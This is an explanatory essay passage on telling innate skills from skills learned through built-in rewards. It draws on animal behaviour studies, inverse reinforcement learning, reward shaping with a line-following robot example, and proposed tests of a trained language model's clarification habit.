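Watkins's question is partly about how much a reward function would have to contain. The reward functions in the cases above could be fairly simple. A duckling might need only a reward for seeing something conspicuous, and a finch might need only a way to compare its song with a memory. A rat's appetite for salt depends on a single measurement of its body's needs.

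Other behaviours seem to need more, because the right action can depend on earlier ones, as it did for the delivery robot that had to keep to the same side in both corridors. Watkins's examples are tying a knot and collecting the items on a shopping list. Suppose that a bird can build the base of a nest in ten ways and finish it in ten ways, and that some finishes suit only some bases. There are 100 possible nests, each of which could be good or bad. A reward that scores the base and the finish separately has only 20 numbers, and adding the two scores for each nest can't represent every pattern of good and bad combinations. Adding a record of the past to the state again solves the problem.

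A half-built nest shows what the bird has already done. The bird can look at the base before choosing how to finish it, so a reward generator that responds to the nest's appearance at each stage could work without memory. A knot also shows most of the steps used to tie it. Song leaves no such record, so a finch needs an internal signal for its place in the sequence. In Gong and colleagues' model, that signal comes from the part of the brain that controls singing.

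One of the slides is only a link to a page about cuckoos, which are harder to explain by learning from reward. European cuckoos grow up in the nests of other species, and the young birds later fly to Africa without their parents. A reward for warmth or food at the end of the journey could help a cuckoo improve its route in later years. But the bird couldn't learn from that reward which way to set off on its first flight, because it wouldn't receive the reward until it had arrived.

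## Tests that separate a built-in skill from a built-in reward

Most cases are less clear than the young cuckoo's first flight, because the observer first sees the behaviour when it is already well established and has no record of how it began. Too many explanations fit an established behaviour for the observer to infer its cause from the behaviour alone.

### Many rewards for one policy

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which rewards would make an observed policy the best one. The main difficulty they identified is that many rewards usually fit the same policy.

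Suppose an observer knows that the line-follower steers perfectly, and assumes that its reward depends only on where the line ends up. Let the reward be c when the line is under the centre sensor, s when it is under either side sensor, and x when the robot loses the line, which ends the run. With γ at 0.9, keeping the line centred forever is worth 10c. If the line is under the left sensor, going straight would bring s now and 9c later, so correct steering is best only if s is no greater than c. Turning away would bring x and then nothing, so x can't be greater than 10c.

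The robot's actual reward, 1 for the centre and 0 otherwise, meets both conditions. So does a reward of 1 for the centre and 0.99 for the sides. A reward of 5 for losing the line also meets them, because a robot that leaves gets 5 once, while staying is worth 10. A reward of 0 everywhere meets them too, since it makes every policy equally good.

Ng and Russell's condition for any environment is

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

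R lists the reward for each state, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state under the observed policy π. P_π and P_a hold the probabilities of reaching each next state by following π or by taking action a. The condition requires the next state under π to be worth at least as much, on average, as the next state after any other action. If every reward is 0, every state is worth 0, so the condition holds for any policy.

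More experiments can remove some of this ambiguity. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a psychologist who can rearrange a mouse's maze to learn what motivates it. The line-follower's engineer could put the robot back at L whenever it loses the line, and let the run continue. A robot that gets 5 for losing the line should then learn to lose it on every move, which is worth 50, while a robot with the original reward should keep following the line.

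Amin and Singh prove that if the experimenter can arrange the environment freely, a small number of experiments identifies any reward that isn't constant, apart from the units and zero point of its scale. But no number of experiments can rule out a reward of zero, because an agent that gains nothing from any action may do anything. The programmed line-follower is such an agent. The proof also assumes that the agent behaves optimally in each new environment. A trained robot does so only after it has relearned, and its first moves in a new maze reflect its old policy.

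### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an agent that may be bad at getting what it wants. They use the term *planner* for whatever turns the agent's reward into a policy, including all its biases and mistakes. The observer sees the policy and has to infer both the planner and the reward.

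They give three ways to split any policy into a planner and a reward. In the first, the planner outputs the policy whatever the reward is, and the reward is zero. In the second, the reward is 1 for each action the policy takes and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The third reverses both parts, so the policy's actions earn −1 and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

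In the line-follower example, the first split describes the programmed robot. The second describes a robot like Lese and Lyman's, whose reward already contains the correct turn. The third describes a robot that follows lines even though its reward penalises doing so.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity alone is not enough to choose between these explanations. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward that together reproduce the policy can't be much simpler than the policy itself, because the policy can be derived from them. The three splits above need only a few lines more than the policy, so they are close to the minimum. One could invent a programming language in which the true explanation is a single symbol, but they argue that the result holds for any reasonable language.

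The trained line-follower's three steering rules are shorter than Q-learning plus a reward, so someone who preferred the simplest explanation would wrongly conclude that the rules were built in.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about the planner or the reward that observation alone can't supply. This is a serious obstacle to their goal of working out what people want so that machines can help them. It is less serious for judging innateness, because an engineer can change the robot as well as watch it. Reversing the reward signal before training would leave the first robot's steering unchanged. Swapping the motor wires before training would identify the second robot, because it would still be rewarded for commanding a left turn at L and so would drive off the line. The third robot would remain indistinguishable from one that gets the opposite reward and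 tries to maximise it, but the two differ only in which sign is called positive, which has no bearing on whether the robot learned to steer.

### What mistakes reveal about the reward

An agent's mistakes can carry more information about its reward than perfect behaviour does. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) calculated how far unlimited data of various kinds would determine a reward. Data from the best policy leaves the most possible rewards, since any reward with the same best actions fits. They also considered an agent that makes errors in a known pattern, choosing each action with probability proportional to e^(βA). A is the action's value minus the best action's value, and β sets how sensitive the agent is to that difference.

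Suppose β is 1 and the line is in the centre. With the original reward, going straight is worth 10 and each turn is worth 9, so the robot goes straight 58% of the time. If the reward for the sides were 0.9 instead of 0, each turn would be worth 9.9 and the robot would go straight only 36% of the time. A perfect robot would go straight every time in both cases.

This works only if the observer knows β. A robot with the second reward and a β of 10 would also go straight 58% of the time. An animal's β isn't known in advance, and its errors may not follow this formula.

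Skalse and colleagues also studied comparisons, in which someone judges which of two stretches of behaviour is better. If the judge's mistakes follow a known, consistent pattern, unlimited comparisons of short stretches determine the reward for every possible move. This works because the frequency of mistakes shows how close two options are, whereas a judge who never made mistakes would reveal only their order.

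These methods assume that there is a reward and estimate what it is. Even when an agent's errors are known, one ambiguity remains, and it also applies to where the agent's built-in content is stored.

### The same content in the reward or in the learner

Engineers often add extra reward to guide a learner, and a careless addition can teach the wrong behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of reward shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. The engineer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds this to the reward for moving from s to s′:

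F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an endless run, the discounted additions are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so these cancel and the total is −Φ(s₀). This total depends only on the starting state, so no policy can gain an advantage from it. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other form of addition may change which policy is best.

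Suppose the line-follower's engineer sets the potential to 1 at C and 0 elsewhere. Arriving at C from the side adds 0.9 to the reward. Leaving C subtracts 1, which counts as 0.9 when discounted by one step, so the robot can't gain extra reward by weaving in and out.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a short note first published in 2003, proves that a Q-learner can get the same benefit without the extra reward. One learner starts with zeros and receives the shaped reward. The other receives the plain reward, but its starting entries equal the potential, so they are 1 at C and 0 at L and R. Both robots begin at L and turn left, which brings the line to the centre and earns 1:

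- Shaped reward: error = 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1.9
- Changed starting values: error = 1 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 1.9

With α at 0.5, the entry for turning left at L rises by 0.95 in both tables. If both robots then go straight, the first receives a reward of 1 and loses 0.1 to shaping, so its error is 0.9. The second robot's error is 1 + 0.9 × 1 − 1, which is also 0.9. The entry for going straight becomes 0.45 in the first table and 1.45 in the second, which in both cases is 0.45 above the entries for turning.

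The pattern continues as long as the two robots have the same experiences. The entries at C always differ by 1 between the tables, in the same direction for every action. A rule that picks the highest entry, with or without occasional random moves, therefore gives both robots the same chance of each action.

For a learner with a table, the conditions for this equivalence are less strict than *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) suggests in calling them "unrealistically strict", because two robots with the same chance of each action will also tend to have the same experiences. Other learners can differ, as the paper says. It cites work showing that some forms of shaping provably speed up learners that build a model of their environment.

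The two built-in parts also affect each other. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the benefit of shaping depends heavily on the learner's starting values. Suppose the engineer uses the best possible value of each state, 10, as its potential. If all entries start at 0, a correct left turn at L leaves the entry for that turn at 0, the same as the entries for actions the robot hasn't tried. If they start at −0.5, the same turn raises its entry to −0.475, and the robot prefers it from then on.

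Wiewiora proved that the knowledge that the centre is a good place to be can be in either the reward generator or the learner, and that nobody could tell which from the robot's behaviour. The proof doesn't show the same for a skill. Neither robot prefers any action before its first move, because a potential over states adds the same amount to every action in a state. Suppose the engineer instead gave each action its own potential and used these as starting entries, with 1 for turning left at L and 0 for the other two actions there. The robot would then start with a preference for the correct turn, which is part of a built-in skill, and would turn correctly at the first attempt.

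Two built-in components can also combine to produce a skill that neither contains. Suppose the robot starts with a model of where each turn leads and values that favour C. If it plans with the model, it will turn left at L before receiving any reward. Its steering then counts as innate, even though nobody wrote a steering rule.

### Six tests and what they predict

Experiments provide better evidence than observation. The tests below distinguish a skill that is entirely built in from one learned through a built-in reward.

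| Test | Prediction for a built-in skill | Prediction for a skill learned from a built-in reward | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the first performance, before any reward | Better than chance | No better than chance | Unrecorded practice, or a body that isn't mature enough |
| Restrict experience during rearing | The skill appears at the first opportunity | The skill appears only after practice that brings reward | Relevant experience that remains, or harm from the restriction |
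| Cancel or reverse the consequences | The behaviour continues | The behaviour fades or reverses | Old habits, or a built-in skill that experience can adjust |
| Alter the body or motors | Errors continue | Errors at first, then recovery | A skill that doesn't depend on particular movements |
| Silence the reward signal before learning | The skill develops as usual | The skill doesn't develop | Effects on movement, or learning without reward |
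| Inspect the mechanism before learning | Preferences among actions are present | A reward is present, without those preferences | Content divided between several parts |

The first test is the most direct. If ten new line-followers all turn the right way on their first move from L, chance is a poor explanation, because ten robots moving at random would all do this only about once in 59,000 attempts. Balkenius (1994), in *Biological Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, repeats an example from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, in which a tick bites anything at 37 °C that smells of butyric acid. No learning is involved, so a tick should bite the first time it encounters both conditions together.

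A poor first performance is harder to interpret, because the body may still be developing. Kingsford faced this problem when he had to guess which social abilities evolution had built into people. He relied on studies of infants, who have had little experience, and on abilities shared across cultures. He admits that humans develop so slowly that learning and maturation may be impossible to tell apart. Even a newborn's ability to recognise emotion in a voice might come from experience in the womb. An ability that every culture shares could also be learned, but Kingsford considers this harmless for his purpose, because a robot could use the ability anywhere.

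### Lorenz and Lehrman on deprivation

Konrad Lorenz, a founder of the modern study of animal behaviour, regarded restricted rearing as a way to identify innate behaviour. In 1953 the psychologist Daniel Lehrman published a critique of Lorenz's theory of instinct, arguing that an experimenter can isolate an animal from other members of its species, but not from its own body or from every feature of its surroundings. A successful performance therefore shows only that the skill doesn't require the experience the experimenter removed.

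Lehrman drew on Zing-Yang Kuo's observations of chick embryos. Long before a chick hatches, its beating heart moves its head up and down, and Kuo thought these movements might contribute to pecking. Lehrman also cited an experiment in which Bernard Riess raised rats without anything they could pick up and carry. When Riess later gave them nesting material, they failed to build normal nests. Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt, a colleague of Lorenz, found that inexperienced rats did build nests when he tested them in their home cages. He suggested Riess's rats had been exploring an unfamiliar cage instead of building.

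Lorenz replied in his 1965 book *Evolution and Modification of Behavior*. He accepted that little can be concluded when a deprived animal fails to show a behaviour, since the conditions may have harmed it or left out something that normally sets off the behaviour. But he thought a good deal could be learned when the behaviour does appear. For example, a male stickleback raised alone will attack a model with a red underside like that of a rival male. Lorenz argued that if the fish never had an experience that could have taught it this, the information must have come from natural selection.

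In 1970 Lehrman replied to Lorenz that knowing why a behaviour suits its environment doesn't explain how it develops in each animal. He was right, but he and Lorenz were largely asking different questions. Lorenz's argument works for judging whether an animal learned a skill if the experimenter takes Lehrman's advice and specifies which experience could have taught it. For example, an engineer who raises a line-following robot without any lines might overlook the dark joints between the floor tiles, on which it could have practised.

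Lorenz's argument, however, doesn't separate a skill from a reward. The information that rivals are red could be part of a built-in attack, or it could make attacking red things rewarding. A stickleback's first response to red would be evidence about whether the attack is built in. To test for a built-in reward, one can let a deprived animal produce the supposed reward through an unfamiliar action, as Bateson and Reese did with their pedal and flashing light.

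The part an experiment tests also depends on what the experimenter removes. Balkenius describes birds that can't hear their own species' song and instead imitate whichever available song best matches a rough built-in standard. If no song is close enough, their singing hardly develops. These birds lack the song they would have used to refine their standard. In 1965 Masakazu Konishi deafened white-crowned sparrows after they had heard an adult's song but before they had begun to sing. Their songs were very abnormal because they had a standard but couldn't compare their own singing with it.

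### Changed consequences and changed bodies

Balkenius suggests changing an animal's environment so that its behaviour no longer helps it. We continue to regard the behaviour as intelligent only if the animal adapts. He concludes that intelligence is the capacity to learn. The procedure is a useful test for learning even if one rejects that definition.

But adaptation shows only that an animal can learn now, and the original behaviour may still have been innate. Balkenius gives the example of the reflex that moves the eyes to keep the image on the retina steady when the head moves. The reflex is essentially fixed, but experience constantly adjusts it. Similarly, a programmed line-follower with a small learner to correct its steering would recover from some changes without having learned the basic rules.

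Failure to learn is also weak evidence, because the experimenter may have chosen the wrong reward. Rats have great difficulty learning to press a bar to avoid a shock. In a variant that Balkenius reports, pressing the bar also removed the rat from the box, and the rats learned easily. An experimenter who had tried only the first version might have decided that rats can't learn to press the bar.

The effect of changing an animal's body depends on what the animal has learned. In a 1930 experiment by Macfarlane, which Balkenius also describes, rats learned to swim through a maze to reach food on a platform. Once they knew the route, Macfarlane drained the maze and they had to run it. They made almost no errors, although running takes different movements from swimming.

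A line-follower with swapped motor wires makes errors because its table assigns a value to each motor command. A table of swimming strokes would have been just as useless to Macfarlane's rats on a dry floor. The rats must have learned something less tied to particular movements, and they already knew how to run. They clearly hadn't inherited the route through the maze, so immediate success with a changed body isn't evidence that a skill is innate.

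The psychologist Edward Tolman took the result to mean that rats learn the layout of a maze, which he called a cognitive map. In another experiment, Macfarlane let rats learn which arm of a T-shaped maze led to food, then rotated the maze 180 degrees and removed the food. Rats that had learned to turn right now turned left, towards where the food had been. Balkenius adds that rats in later experiments sometimes kept turning right, and that without landmarks, a turn may be all they can learn. The swimming experiment rules out a fixed sequence of strokes, but he doesn't think it proves that rats have a map.

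An altered body can also expose parts of the reward that the animal has never encountered. With correct wiring, commanding a left turn from L never loses the line, so watching the robot can't show what reward it would get if that command did lose the line. Swapping the wires makes the command lose the line. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the reward can depend on both an action and its result, even complete knowledge of the agent's values in one environment may leave the reward almost unconstrained wherever the same actions have different results. An experimenter who predicts that the animal will recover is therefore assuming that its reward depends on where it ends up and not on how it got there.

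### Silencing the reward and inspecting the mechanism

Silencing the reward works much better as a test before learning than after. A new line-follower with no reward keeps a table full of zeros and never learns to steer. If a trained robot loses its reward but keeps updating its table, the entry for going straight at C falls from 10 to 9.5, then 9.03, then 8.57, which is below the entries for turning, so the robot begins to weave. It still won't choose to leave the line, because the entries for leaving are 0 and the others only shrink towards 0. If the engineer has switched off the trained robot's updates, silencing the reward has no effect.

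A drug that blocks the reward signal may also make an animal sluggish, so the experimenter should check that the animal can still do things that don't depend on recent learning. A skill that develops normally without the signal isn't necessarily built in, since animals and robots can learn a good deal without reward.

Inspection can settle cases that no behavioural test could. Wiewiora's two robots behave alike, but one has a 1 in its starting table and the other has extra terms in its reward code. Interpreting the table requires knowing how the rest of the system uses it, because if the robot chose the lowest entry instead of the highest, the same table would describe the opposite preferences. Nobody can yet read an animal's brain this completely, so biologists have to combine partial inspection with the other tests.

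### Testing a trained model

A language model is easier to test than an animal if its developer has kept the right files. Suppose a model usually asks for clarification when an instruction is ambiguous, and an outsider wants to know whether reward training taught it to. The developer has published the reward code and the *starting checkpoint*, the model as saved just before that training. The model had already learned from text by then, so "built in" can only mean present before reward training.

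The outsider could first give the checkpoint 1,000 ambiguous instructions. If it asks for clarification 850 times and the finished model does so 900 times, the habit was mostly there already. If it asks only 20 times, the later training probably produced the habit. The outsider should try several prompts before deciding, since the earlier experiments with Qwen showed that a poor prompt can hide an ability.

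The next step is to retrain copies of the checkpoint with different rewards. If the original reward taught the habit, it should do so again, the reversed reward should nearly eliminate the habit, and a random reward should leave it at about 20 in 1,000. If the random reward raises it to 600, the training method is strengthening an existing habit, as Shao and colleagues believe happened with Qwen. Giving every answer the same reward would be a poor substitute for the random reward, because under GRPO no answer would then be above average and the reward wouldn't change the model. Each version needs several runs because the results of random rewards vary so much.

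The reward code may show how much the model had to discover. If it rewards every clarifying question, it specifies the behaviour almost as directly as Lese and Lyman's reward specified the turn. If it rewards the model only when the user ends up with what they wanted, the model had to discover that asking helps. The outsider could also change how the model asks, for instance by making it use a separate tool instead of writing to the user. This is like altering a robot's motors. A model that needs retraining to use the tool may have learned a form of words, whereas one that switches at once has learned something more general, as Macfarlane's rats did.

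If the company provides only the finished model, most of these tests are impossible, because an outsider can't observe the first performance or repeat the training without the reward. A user could discourage questions during a conversation, and the model might stop asking them, but that would only show how it responds to the text of that conversation. Some companies let customers train a model further, so a customer could reverse the reward. This would show whether the habit can change, but many built-in skills can change too.

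An outsider who has the checkpoint but not the reward code could establish that the habit appeared in the final stage of training, but not whether reward produced it or whether the developer had also shown the model examples of good questions. An outsider who has only the reward code could see whether the reward specifies the behaviour, but not whether the model would have behaved that way without it. An outsider with neither has only the company's own account of the training and comparisons with similar models whose checkpoints are public. A similar model may have learned from different text, so it is about as reliable a guide as a related species is to an animal that nobody has raised under controlled conditions.
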